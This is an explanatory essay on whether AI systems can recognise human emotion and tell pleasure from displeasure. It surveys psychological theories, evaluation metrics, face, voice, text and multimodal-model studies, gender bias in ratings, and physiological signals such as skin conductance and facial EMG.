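# Can AI recognise human emotion and tell pleasure from displeasure?

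## What does it mean to recognise an emotion or a pleasure?

Automatic emotion recognition is the use of computers to infer something about people's emotions from signals such as facial movements, tone of voice, written words, posture, heart rate and the electrical conductance of the skin. It is part of affective computing, a field that the engineer Rosalind Picard founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a technical report in 1995. In *Affective Computing*, Picard defined the field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Few colleagues took it seriously at first. In a later essay of the same title, Picard (2010) recalled that a journal rejected the manuscript and that one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. Anyone can now download emotion recognition software. Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAHBU*, released a free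 toolkit that estimates expression, pleasantness, pain, depression and personality from images or video of a face.

"Recognising an emotion" can mean several tasks, and a system may do well at one but fail at another. The example of a disappointing present illustrates the difference.

### A smile at the wrong present

Developmental psychologists have a routine for producing disappointment in the laboratory. A child ranks a few small objects and one adult promises the favourite, but a second adult hands over the least liked one. *Emotion Regulation Profiles Using Multiple Components and Contexts* describes a version in which the second adult sits doing paperwork for a minute, then leaves the child alone for another minute before the first adult returns, explains the mistake and hands over the right toy. Children often smile at the wrong toy. *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*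 reviews an experiment in which preschoolers smiled more over an undesirable gift when the experimenter was in the room than when they unwrapped it alone. Psychologists call the social norm behind such a smile a display rule.

Visser, Krahmer and Swerts (2015), in *Children's spontaneous emotional expressions while receiving (un)wanted prizes*, compared how happy children said they were with a prize and how happy they looked to adults. They had 86 Dutch children, aged 8 or 11, play a guessing game that was rigged to end in a tie, after which the experimenter gave each child either a large first prize or a small consolation prize. Within ten seconds, the children rated how happy they were with it on a five-point scale of drawn faces. First prizes averaged 4.86 and consolation prizes 2.95, with no detectable difference between the age groups. The researchers then showed muted clips of 72 of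 the reactions to 42 adults, who rated how happy each child looked on a seven-point scale. The adults rated the 8-year-olds as happier with the first prize (4.93) than with the consolation prize (4.04). For the 11-year-olds, the ratings were 4.54 and 4.40, a difference that was not statistically significant. The adults mostly missed the older children's disappointment, even though those children had reported as much of it as the younger ones.

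We can distinguish four emotions in a scene like this. The *felt* emotion is what the child experiences, here disappointment. The *expressed* emotion is what the child's face, voice and posture show, whether on purpose or not. The *perceived* emotion is what an observer thinks the child is feeling. The *evoked* emotion is what the observer may feel on seeing the child, perhaps relief if the observer chose the present. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) draws much the same distinctions for text. Given a tweet by Sara, one can ask what Sara feels, what she is trying to convey, what a reader called Li thinks she feels, or what Li feels on reading it. Mohammad regards the first framing as common in the scientific literature and perhaps the most open to misuse.

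In her 1995 report, Picard distinguishes a person's emotional state, which nobody else can observe directly, from the expression that lets others guess at it. She uses "recognizing emotions" to mean measuring outward behaviour that very probably corresponds to some underlying emotion. In one of the models she proposes, a person is always in one of a few hidden states, such as interest, joy or distress, and moves between them with certain probabilities. Each state makes some observations, such as a particular inflection of the voice, more likely than others. The computer works out which sequence of hidden states best explains a series of observations. The result is always an inference, and its accuracy depends on the assumed link between states and observations.

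### Categories and dimensions

The builder of a recogniser also has to decide what form its output will take. One option is a list of named categories. Wu and colleagues give a typical list for faces: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Theorists have never fully agreed on the names or the number of categories, and those Picard surveyed in 1995 proposed anywhere from two to twenty basic emotions.

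The other option is to place a feeling on a few continuous scales. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and *arousal* (some papers call it activation) is how activated or calm it is. Researchers commonly score both from −1 to 1. Rage would have very negative valence and high arousal, boredom somewhat negative valence and low arousal, and contentment positive valence and low arousal. These two scores lose some information. Fear and anger get similar scores because both are unpleasant and agitated, and partly for this reason some theorists add a third scale, dominance, for how far a person feels in control. Mixed feelings are also hard to represent. Picard cites an account of melancholy as a blend of love and sadness, but a single valence score can't record the two separately.

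Telling pleasure from displeasure means judging valence, and arousal and emotion categories are poor substitutes for it. Arousal doesn't separate the two, because thrilled people and terrified people are both highly aroused. Categories work better, but surprise can be welcome or horrible, and many pleasures, such as a warm bath or the end of a headache, have no emotion word. A system could also confuse fear with anger and still be right that the person feels bad. It does need a dependable zero point, because it has to judge which side of neutral the feeling falls on.

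### Three accounts of outward signs

How much a face or voice can reveal about emotion or pleasure depends on how feelings produce outward signs, and psychologists disagree about this at a fairly basic level.

Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman did most to establish, holds that people evolved a small set of emotions for dealing with recurring situations, each with its own pattern of behaviour. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* describes the proposed link between emotion and behaviour as a kind of "one-to-one" correspondence. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts the best-known study, in which Ekman asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for instance, their child had died. American viewers recognised the expressions with high accuracy. *Facial Expressions of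 Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* explains that Ekman and colleagues went on to specify the expected faces movement by movement, using a coding system that numbers the visible actions of the facial muscles. Happiness, for example, combines raised cheeks with lip corners pulled upwards. The theory therefore predicts that the same emotion will produce much the same face anywhere, unless a display rule interferes. Even then, the interference should leave traces. A polite smile over a bad present, for instance, should tend to lack the wrinkling around the eyes that Ekman took to mark a felt smile.

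The theory of constructed emotion, developed by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, predicts no such signature. According to the outline in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, the theory holds that an emotion results when the brain makes sense of sensations from the world and from inside the body, using concepts learned from experience and from other people. Episodes given the same emotion name can therefore look quite different, and the same facial movement can occur in many different emotions. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett illustrates this with a close-up of a woman's face. Its emotional meaning changes when the reader learns that it shows Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. If Barrett is right, a recogniser that has only the face lacks some of the information it would need, and more photographs of faces will not supply it. In *The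 Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) call this theory and Ekman's "intrinsically irreconcilable", arguing that they start from incommensurate assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

Appraisal theory explains emotion by how a person evaluates an event. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out the psychologist Klaus Scherer's version, in which a person checks in sequence whether the event is new, whether it is pleasant in itself, whether it helps or obstructs their goals, and whether they can cope with it. Each result adds its own movements to the face, so the expression builds up over time. In fear, suddenness raises the brows and upper eyelids, the sense of being obstructed lowers the brows and tightens the lips, and the sense of having little power stretches the mouth. The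 theory predicts these partial movements and their order more than a complete "fear face", and Scherer and colleagues treat the prediction as an approximate guide because the same muscles do many other jobs. Two people who appraise the same event differently should show different faces. The theory also covers the polite smile by distinguishing *push* effects, which come from the internal state, from *pull* effects, which shape an expression to fit a social model. It ties valence to the checks for pleasantness and for whether the event serves the person's goals, and these can give different results. A child may find a small prize pleasant even though it isn't the one they were hoping for.

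### How a recogniser learns, and how researchers mark it

Engineers build these systems without waiting for the theorists to agree. To build one that reads valence from video, they collect clips, convert each frame into numbers, and have people label each frame with a valence rating. The program, now usually a neural network, predicts the rating for a frame, and a training procedure repeatedly compares such predictions with the labels and adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the error. The engineers then test the finished system on *held-out* clips, which were not used in training, because a good score on familiar clips might only show that the network has memorised them. *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (2026) gives the official division of Aff-Wild2, a widely used collection, as 356 videos for training, 76 for development (choosing between versions of a system) and 162 for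 the final test. No person appears in more than one group, so a system cannot improve its test score by having learned one individual's habits.

For ratings on a scale, the usual mark is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

CCC = 2ρσxσy / (σx² + σy² + (μx − μy)²)

Here x stands for the system's ratings and y for the labels. The μ terms are their averages, the σ terms are their standard deviations (how widely the ratings spread), and ρ is the ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Identical ratings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0. Suppose a system tracks the labels perfectly (ρ = 1) and both spreads are 0.2, but every rating is 0.2 too high. The top of the fraction is 2 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the bottom is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.12. The score is therefore 0.67, even though the ordinary correlation is 1.

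The penalty makes sense for pleasure and displeasure, since that reader will report a mildly unpleasant −0.1 as a mildly pleasant +0.1. But you can't tell from the CCC alone what went wrong. A reader with the right average and spread but a correlation of only 0.67 also scores 0.67, and it would be much worse for telling whether a person was cheering up. *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) reports CCCs of 0.51 for valence and 0.62 for arousal on Aff-Wild2 with a fairly light system, against 0.24 and 0.20 for a baseline.

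All such scores measure agreement with the labels, so their meaning depends heavily on who did the labelling. Labels can be *self-reports*, which are the person's own ratings, or *third-party labels*, which someone else supplies after watching, listening or reading. Third-party labels are far easier to get, because annotators can add them to any recording at any time, while a self-report at the time requires somebody to have asked for it. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, knew of only two collections of speech in which the speakers had rated their own valence and arousal.

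They used both observers' ratings and speakers' own ratings to test how much a model's score depends on whose ratings it is compared with. One of their models was trained on podcast speech labelled by observers, then rated a set of monologues that were not in its training data. For arousal, it scored 0.48 against other observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. A model that used the transcripts scored 0.64 for valence against observers' ratings and about 0.31 against the speakers'. The comparison is inexact because the observers rated short segments and the speakers rated whole monologues, but the arousal score stayed low even when the model's segment ratings were averaged over each monologue.

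Human annotators have similar trouble. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service chats, agreement between participants' labels for their own emotions and those of outside annotators averaged 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fine distinctions between emotions do not fully explain the disagreement. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues merged 28 emotion categories into seven broad groups, and both people and language models still struggled to match the writers' own labels. A network trained on outside annotators' labels therefore learns to predict what observers would say, which may differ from what the person felt. Self-reports have faults too, so training on them would not fully solve the problem, but they are at least meant to describe the felt emotion.

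### Reading, knowing and caring

Picard's 1995 report describes an imaginary computer piano teacher that watches the pupil's face as well as the playing. It can tell interest, pleasure and distress apart, and it slows down or offers harder pieces accordingly, trying to maximise pleasure and interest while keeping distress low. We can ask three separate questions about such a teacher. The first is whether it reads the signal, meaning that its output matches the labels on faces it has not seen before, which is what a CCC measures. The second is whether it knows the feeling, meaning that when it registers pleasure, the pupil really is pleased and not just being polite. The third is whether it cares about the pupil, meaning that the pupil's welfare guides what it does, even when the exercise worth doing is frustrating. Caring is separate from reading and knowing, since a swindler can read and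 know a victim's feelings well, while a devoted parent can misread a child for years.

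## How do machines read emotion from faces, voices and words?

*Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys three generations of systems for reading emotion. In the first, engineers chose which features of a face or voice to measure and fed the measurements to a fairly simple statistical classifier. In the second, neural networks learned their own features from labelled recordings. In the third, a large language model takes in pictures and sound along with text, and answers questions about them in words. The older methods are still in use, sometimes as parts of newer systems.

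### Faces

A program that reads faces first has to find the face. A detector searches each video frame for anything that looks like a face, and the program crops the frame to that region. Cropping removes the rest of the scene, including the present in the example of the disappointing present.

Many systems then describe the face in terms of muscle movements. Ekman's Facial Action Coding System has 44 numbered *action units* for these movements. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks, unit 9 wrinkles the nose and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Ekman's felt smile combines units 6 and 12. People need training to code these movements by eye, but software can now estimate many of them.

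Keinert and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition of 16 Distinct Emotions From Smartphone Videos*, built a typical system of this kind. A free program called OpenFace estimates whether each of 18 action units is present in a frame and, for 17 of them, how strong it is, so each frame becomes a list of 35 numbers. A neural network processes these lists in order and keeps a running summary. A step called attention then gives more weight to the most informative frames, and a small final network turns the result into a probability for each emotion.

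The alternative is to skip the action units and let a network find useful patterns in the pixels. In a fully end-to-end system, training adjusts every step from picture to label. Keinert and colleagues tried something in between, using a network already trained on large collections of faces. It turned each frame into 2,048 numbers, none of which has a meaning anyone can name. On a choice of 16 emotions, the system scored 52.9% with action units and 41.7% with the learned features. The training set contained only 37 people, and with so few faces, a short list of well-chosen measurements probably gives a network less to memorise.

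### Voices

Older voice systems measured features that a listener could also describe, mainly pitch, loudness and tempo. They summarised each feature over a whole utterance, for example as an average and a range, and passed these summaries to a classifier.

Most current systems start with a *self-supervised speech encoder*, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. Engineers train the encoder on many hours of speech without emotion labels. They hide short stretches of the recording and train the network to work out what belongs in the gaps, which requires it to learn regularities in how people speak. They then add a small output layer and train it on a much smaller set of recordings with emotion labels. The encoder supplies a detailed description of the sound, and the output layer learns which parts of it go with, say, high arousal.

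In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) scored each utterance for valence, arousal and dominance using a wav2vec 2.0 encoder whose output layer was trained on labelled podcasts. As a check, they ran a WavLM system on the same speech, and its scores correlated with the first set at between 0.77 and 0.90, depending on the dimension. The two encoders give largely similar scores, but swapping one for the other would change the results somewhat.

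### Words

The simplest way to read emotion from text is to look words up. Jing and Laban used a public list of words that people had rated for valence, arousal and dominance, with scores between −1 and 1. Their program averages the scores of all the listed words in a transcript. The method needs little computation and is easy to inspect, but it ignores how words combine, so "happy" still raises the valence score of "I was not happy". It also fails when the feeling lies in the event and no single word expresses it, as in "They gave my desk to somebody else". Only 2,074 of 2,610 lines from the television comedy *Friends* contained a word on the list, and the rest couldn't be scored at all.

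A language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, including many accounts of what happened to people and how they reacted. From the sentence about the desk, it can infer that the speaker has lost something they wanted to keep, that another person caused the loss, and that hurt or anger is likely. This resembles appraisal theory, in which emotion depends on how an event affects a person's goals. But a correct answer doesn't show that the model follows those steps, since it may only have learned which kinds of sentence people tend to call angry.

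Jing and Laban's results suggest how much this adds. When they matched the average word-list scores of each *Friends* line to the nearest of seven emotions, they got 18.8% right. GPT-audio, an OpenAI model that accepts both text and sound, got about 60% right from the transcripts alone. On a set of sentences written to express particular emotions, the word-list method got 73.3% right and GPT-audio about 82%. GPT-audio's advantage was largest where the wording was least explicit, as expected if it was using the situation. But the *Friends* scripts may also have been in its training data.

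### Why the voice carries arousal and the words carry valence

An agitated person breathes harder and tenses the muscles that control the voice, which tends to make speech higher, louder and faster. This happens in both delight and rage, so pitch and loudness are good clues to arousal but much weaker clues to valence. Words are much better clues to valence than to arousal, because people mostly talk about what has happened and whether it was good or bad. A speaker might shout both "we won" and "we lost", but the last word shows whether the news is good.

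*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on Question Time in the Canadian House of Commons. One group rated short segments of speeches from transcripts, and another rated the same segments from video. Across 627 segments, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71 for sentiment (in effect, valence) but only 0.12 for arousal. The words alone conveyed much of the valence that viewers perceived, but readers' arousal ratings captured something different from what viewers rated. Ratings were reasonably consistent within each group, so careless rating can't explain the low correlation for arousal.

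The video also showed faces and gestures, so this was not a pure test of the voice. The division is not absolute either, since listeners can infer something about valence from a sob without any words. Modern speech encoders blur it further because they pick up some of the words along with the tone. Still, the voice alone is a poor guide to whether someone feels pleasure or displeasure, and people feel a great deal that they never put into words.

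### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model combines these signals. One encoder converts images or video into lists of numbers, and another does the same for sound. Small adapter networks then convert these numbers into the form the language model uses to represent words. The model processes them with a written instruction, such as "rate how pleasant this person's feeling is from 1 to 9", and generates its answer one piece of text at a time. It does not need training for that particular task.

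Researchers can get a finer rating than a whole number by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 5 a probability of 0.2, 6 a probability of 0.5 and 7 a probability of 0.3, the weighted average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.1. Licht obtained scores this way, as did Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) in *E3mo-Bench*, one of the broadest recent tests of such models.

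Gao and colleagues tested 16 models on 2,524 videos from eight existing collections, many of them clips from films and television. The questions were about the emotion a person on screen expressed for about half the videos, and about the emotion the video would evoke in a viewer for the rest, most of which showed no visible face. Fifteen volunteers rated 383 of the videos on nine-point scales. For the other videos, annotators compared two at a time, judging, for instance, which was more positive, and a statistical procedure converted 35,639 of these comparisons into ratings. None of the ratings is a self-report by the person in the video.

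The models answered yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, some about one video and some comparing two. The table shows the best score any model achieved on each kind of question.

| What the question was about | Chance | Best score, expressed emotion | Best score, evoked emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion category | 36% | 68% | 64% |
| Valence | 43% | 65% | 62% |
| Arousal | 43% | 61% | 60% |
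| Dominance | 43% | 55% | 54% |

For expressed emotion, the best model beat chance by 32 percentage points on categories but by 22 on valence. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data contained more tasks involving named emotions. Unreliable labels are a less likely explanation, because the volunteers' averaged ratings were more consistent for valence than for the other two scales, with a reliability of 0.89 out of 1. Comparing two videos was much harder for the models than judging one. GPT-5.4 answered 70% of the questions about single videos of people correctly, but no model got more than 55% on pairs, where chance was 40%.

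The same models look better when they give ratings. Qwen3-Omni, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated expressed emotion with a correlation with human ratings of 0.76 for valence and 0.69 for arousal. These figures are consistent with the table because an ordinary correlation, unlike the CCC, isn't lowered by a constant error in level. A model can therefore rank people's pleasure quite well and still put many mild cases on the wrong side of zero.

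Two features of the study's design limit what these results show. GPT-5.4 did best when the models had to name emotions in their own words, but for most of the videos it had drafted the emotion lists that human annotators then checked, which may have favoured its choice of words. GPT-5.4 and the other commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also received the pictures without the sound. Both models have since been superseded, and the best current systems may well do better.

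### When tone and words conflict

People's words and tone of voice often conflict. Jing and Laban tested whether this causes errors in audio language models. For each utterance, they had one set of valence, arousal and dominance scores from the words and another from the voice. They measured the distance between the two sets as points in three-dimensional space, and a statistical model converted that distance into a probability that the words and voice conflicted. The resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human judgements of conflict, which makes it a usable but rough measure.

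They used three collections of speech: scripted emotional sentences, lines from *Friends*, and unscripted opinion videos. When GPT-audio received both the transcript and the sound, conflict raised its chance of error in all three. A rise of one standard deviation in the conflict score multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.25 for the scripted sentences, 1.20 for the opinion videos and 1.15 for *Friends*. These effects are modest: if the model would otherwise get 10% of the scripted sentences wrong, such a rise would increase its error rate to about 12%.

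Jing and Laban suggest that the model has trouble combining conflicting channels. Simple classifiers, given only the six scores for words and voice, did *better* on conflicting utterances from the scripted set, because a wide gap between words and voice was itself a clue to the emotion. They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, since the classifiers had trained on labelled examples from that set and the language models had not.

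Jing and Laban's evidence for this account is strongest for the scripted sentences, where conflict made errors less likely when GPT-audio had only the transcript and more likely when it also had the audio. In the opinion videos, conflict raised errors just as much when the model had only the transcript, so conflicting channels can't explain the increase. Some of those utterances may have been hard to read. Two other models, from Alibaba and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, showed no statistically clear effect on *Friends* or the opinion videos, although the samples were smaller.

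Adding the voice did not always help, either. With detailed instructions, GPT-audio's accuracy on the scripted sentences rose from 81% to 91% when it received the sound, but on *Friends* it fell from 61% to 54%. Jing and Laban also cite experiments with speech whose words and tone deliberately conflicted. Audio language models relied on the words far more often than the voice, even when told to trust the voice, whereas human listeners often rely on the tone. A model that favours the words will tend to mistake a bitter "wonderful" for pleasure.

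### Why good scores can mislead

High scores are easiest to get when people are acting out emotions. Keinert and colleagues asked 63 people, mostly students, to each convey a particular emotion in a smartphone video, with suggestions for the face and body and a set sentence to say. The emotion they were asked to convey was the correct label. The researchers compared their software with three psychology students who had first studied labelled examples. At telling the four negative emotions from the twelve positive ones, the software scored 92.9% and the students 91.0%. At choosing among all 16 emotions, the software was right 54.2% of the time and the students 85.9%.

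The first result doesn't solve the problem of telling pleasure from displeasure, because the software was separating performances of pleasant emotions from performances of unpleasant ones, and the performers were trying to make the difference visible. The sentences may also have helped. Everyone said the same words for a given emotion, so although the videos were silent, mouth movements could have revealed the emotion to the software or the students.

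Spontaneous expressions are much harder to read. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) reports a test of AFFDEX, a widely used commercial program, on 250 clips from five collections. The people in the clips were reacting, mostly to films chosen to stir a particular emotion. AFFDEX identified the correct emotion out of five in 34.4% of the clips, compared with 20% by chance. It got 94% of the happy clips right, but only 24% of the surprised and disgusted clips, 16% of the fearful and 14% of the sad.

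Even the 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the program labelled more than half of all the clips happy and only about 36% of those were. It labelled 62% of the fearful clips and 59% of the disgusted ones happy, so it often failed to tell pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. Its happiness score depended mainly on the pull of the lip corners, and people also smile when they are nervous or uncomfortable. Some people may really have been amused by a film meant to disgust them, in which case "happy" was the correct label. Posed training data is not an obvious explanation for the errors, because AFFDEX's makers had trained it on spontaneous expressions. A newer system might do better, but it would still have to distinguish happy smiles from nervous or uncomfortable ones.

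Scores can also be too high because the system has already learned the habits of the people in the test. To measure how much individuals differ, Keinert and colleagues trained a simple classifier on all their participants except one and tested it on the person left out. Its scores ranged from 4.4% to 39.8% depending on the person, while guessing would give 6.25%. They trained and tested their main system on different people.

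In *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices*, Aldenhoven, Nissen and colleagues (2026) asked 31 adults to pose seven emotions for an iPhone, whose depth camera measures 52 facial movements. They averaged the measurements for each emotion into a typical pattern, then gave each recording the label of the pattern it most resembled. This simple method was right 68.3% of the time, while three human raters averaged 58.9%. However, the typical patterns came from all the recordings of an emotion, apparently including the one being tested. The software also used each person's other recordings to adjust its measurements to that person's range of movement. The raters saw the clips in random order and had no such adjustment to help them, so the result does not show that a phone would read a stranger's face more accurately than a person would.

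The agreement they report between raters is also puzzlingly low, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement. Raters who each pick the right answer from seven options more than half the time should agree with one another fairly often.

Repeated sentences can inflate a score much as repeated people can. The scripted collection that Jing and Laban used contains a fixed set of sentences, each written for one emotion. They trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the transcripts, and it scored perfectly because it only had to recognise the sentences. The same method scored 0.24 out of 1 on the opinion videos and 0.27 on *Friends*.

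The hardest test for a system is a set of recordings unlike those on which it did well. Aldenhoven and colleagues ran a newer version of OpenFace on their iPhone videos. Its emotion network had been trained on a large set of labelled photographs. It correctly labelled 60% of the frames showing disgust but only 30% of those showing sadness, and it labelled 47% of the fearful frames as surprised. The expressions were posed and well lit, which should have made them easier to recognise.

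Licht made a similar comparison with multimodal language models. In the easier set, 24 actors spoke two bland sentences with different emotions, at normal or strong intensity. The harder set was the Canadian parliamentary speeches. The best model's ratings of emotional intensity correlated at 0.715 with average human ratings for the actors, while the best correlation for arousal was 0.456 for the politicians. Human ratings contain some noise, so even a perfect model would not reach 1. Licht corrected for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For the politicians, this gives 0.456 / √0.83, or about 0.50, still well below the actors' corrected correlation of 0.83.

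The human ratings had a fairly similar spread in both sets, so the drop doesn't seem to be due to the politicians varying less, which would have made them harder to rank. Background noise and movement don't seem to explain it either, since masking the background and cleaning up the sound brought no consistent improvement. The two tasks did differ slightly, because intensity is not quite the same as arousal. Deep sadness, for example, can be intense but low in arousal. The actors' recordings have also been public since 2018, so the models may have been trained on them. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tested a model on the actors and then used it on the politicians would be far too confident in the results.

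The problem also affected valence. The models rated the politicians' sentiment better than their arousal, but they rated sentiment worse from video than from the transcript alone. The video contains everything in the transcript and more, so these models were evidently not making full use of it.

### Differences between men and women

An average score can also hide lower accuracy for some groups. In *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions*, AFFDEX identified the emotion correctly in 40.0% of the men's clips and 28.8% of the women's. The gap was widest for disgust, at 40% for men and 8% for women. The figures for individual emotions are imprecise because each is based on 25 clips per sex, but the overall difference was statistically significant.

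Licht measured whether models' ratings were systematically too high or too low compared with human ratings. For the actors, every model underestimated intensity, and four of the five in the main comparison did so significantly more for men. The largest gap was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the politicians, the gaps were between about 0.02 and 0.04, and four of the five models again rated women as more aroused, relative to men, than human raters did. The fifth erred in the opposite direction.

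It is hard to say how much of this is the models' own bias. Human raters also judged the actresses more intense than the actors, by about 0.055 on the same scale, even when men and women had the same instructions. The women may have expressed more, or the raters may have expected them to. If the raters were biased, a model that matched them perfectly would score well while reproducing their bias, and the models Licht tested would be adding to it.

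These studies provide much less evidence about other groups. The five collections in the AFFDEX test recorded age and ethnic background so inconsistently that the researchers could compare only men and women. Aldenhoven and colleagues' participants were mostly white, and all 13 people in Keinert and colleagues' test set were white women aged 18 to 24.

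## What do the body and the brain reveal about pleasure?

Several of the bodily signals that are easiest to record respond in mostly the same way to pleasure and displeasure, so they are little help in telling the two apart. Signals from inside the body might still reveal feelings that a face conceals, because people can control their expressions more easily than their sweating. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls such signals a "direct, involuntary window into emotional states", but an involuntary signal can distinguish pleasure from displeasure only if the two affect it differently.

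### Skin, heart, breath and pupils

The autonomic nervous system runs organs such as the heart and the sweat glands, mostly without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for exertion, and its parasympathetic branch has more influence at rest.

Skin conductance measures sweating. Sweat contains salt, so damp skin carries electricity better, which electrodes on the palm or wrist can detect. Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues (2020), in *Read My Face*, recorded it from 43 students who looked at 60 pictures for three seconds each. The pictures were pleasant (babies, landscapes), unpleasant (mutilations, pollution) or neutral (household objects). The students then viewed them again and rated how they felt. Skin conductance began to differ between emotional and neutral pictures only in the fourth second. Averaged over the students, its correlation across pictures was 0.40 with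 rated arousal and −0.13 with rated valence. The valence correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Skin conductance can still respond to strong feelings of either sign. In *Locus of emotion influences psychophysiological reactions to music*, it was higher for positive music, and slightly higher for negative music, than for music in between.

Electrodes on the chest can time each heartbeat. A smartwatch usually uses photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and detects the change in blood volume with each pulse. Both methods measure heart rate and its variability, which is how much the gap between beats changes. Part of this variability follows the breath, because the heart speeds up a little as we inhale and slows as we exhale. The parasympathetic branch produces most of that rhythm, so the rhythm tends to weaken under stress or excitement. Patel, Dixit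 and Bhagat (2025), in *Autonomic arousal to emojis*, gave 100 adults a task that combined emojis with emotional words. Participants had higher skin conductance and a weaker breathing rhythm in the heartbeat than in a neutral version of the task, whether or not the emoji matched the word.

A stretchy band around the chest can record breathing, and a camera close to the eye can record pupil size, which increases with arousal but also in dim light. *egoEMOTION* (2025) compared these signals with heart signals and skin conductance by using each to predict whether people had rated their own valence and arousal as high or low. The classifiers were tested only on people they had not been trained on. They were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. For arousal, all four signals scored between 0.75 and 0.77, against 0.64 for random guessing. For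 valence, guessing scored 0.55, skin conductance 0.64, the heart 0.67, breathing 0.69 and pupil size 0.73.

A motion sensor in the participants' glasses scored 0.75 for valence, which makes the pupil's score less encouraging than it looks. The sensor measures only movement, so the classifier may partly have recognised what people were doing. If some activities were more enjoyable than others, that alone would raise the score.

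Excitement and fear look alike in these signals because both can prepare a person to act. Someone running towards a friend needs as much blood and oxygen as someone running away from a dog. The same emotion can also lead to different actions, since an angry person may shout, cry or sit very still.

### The search for bodily fingerprints

If basic emotion theory is right, anger and fear might still have distinct patterns of autonomic signals, even if no single signal separates them. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested this by pooling 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions in adults. For each signal, they calculated the average change from a resting baseline in standard deviations, so 0.5 means a rise of half a standard deviation.

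| Signal | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Brief rises in skin conductance | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

All of these changes were increases, and happiness looked much like sadness. Heart rate variability did not change reliably in any of the emotions. The average changes in anger and fear were often larger, but they varied widely between studies. The method of inducing the emotion, such as films or memories, explained little of this variation.

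Siegel and colleagues then trained a classifier on all the signals together, in case the fingerprint lay in the combination. It chose the correct category out of six (five emotions and neutral) in 31.5% of cases. Answering "anger" every time would have done about as well, because roughly 31% of the samples in the meta-analysis were anger. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time if the six categories were equally common.

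This is strong evidence against a simple fingerprint, but it has limits. The classifier worked on averages from whole studies, and the researchers estimated more than half of the values because few studies had measured every signal. Laboratory films may also be too mild to produce a full pattern. Barrett, whose theory predicts the result, was one of the senior authors. An earlier review of 134 studies, summarised in *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, found a more consistent pattern for anger, with heart rate usually rising and its variability falling. Siegel and colleagues object that the review counted the most common direction of change without giving larger studies more weight. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* also reports bodily states that occurred more often during some emotional film clips than others, but everyone saw the clips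 in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed.

Siegel and colleagues tested emotion categories and left pleasure and displeasure for separate work. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* lists heart rate among the signals that change with valence. But since the heart speeds up on average in both anger and happiness, a faster pulse can't by itself show whether a person feels pleasure or displeasure.

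### The muscles that smile and frown

Siegel and colleagues excluded facial electromyography (EMG) because researchers generally take it to track pleasantness and not particular emotions. Facial EMG uses small electrodes on the skin to detect electrical activity in the muscles underneath, including contractions too weak to see. The most useful muscles are the *zygomaticus major*, which pulls up the corners of the lips, and the *corrugator supercilii*, which draws the brows together.

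Höfling and colleagues recorded both muscles along with skin conductance and subtracted the frowning activity from the smiling activity. Across pictures, the difference correlated at 0.78 with rated valence. It separated pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures almost at once, whereas camera software running at the same time could not tell unpleasant pictures from neutral ones. Between one and two seconds into viewing, the difference averaged 1.54 for pleasant pictures, −0.19 for neutral ones and −1.41 for unpleasant ones. Because pleasure and displeasure push the measurement in opposite directions, it provides roughly the zero point needed to read valence, which skin conductance can't provide.

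But the correlation of 0.78 is based on responses to each picture averaged over 43 people. Individuals varied widely, and the standard deviation for pleasant pictures was 3.42, more than twice the average response. So one person's muscle response to one picture is a much less reliable guide to pleasure.

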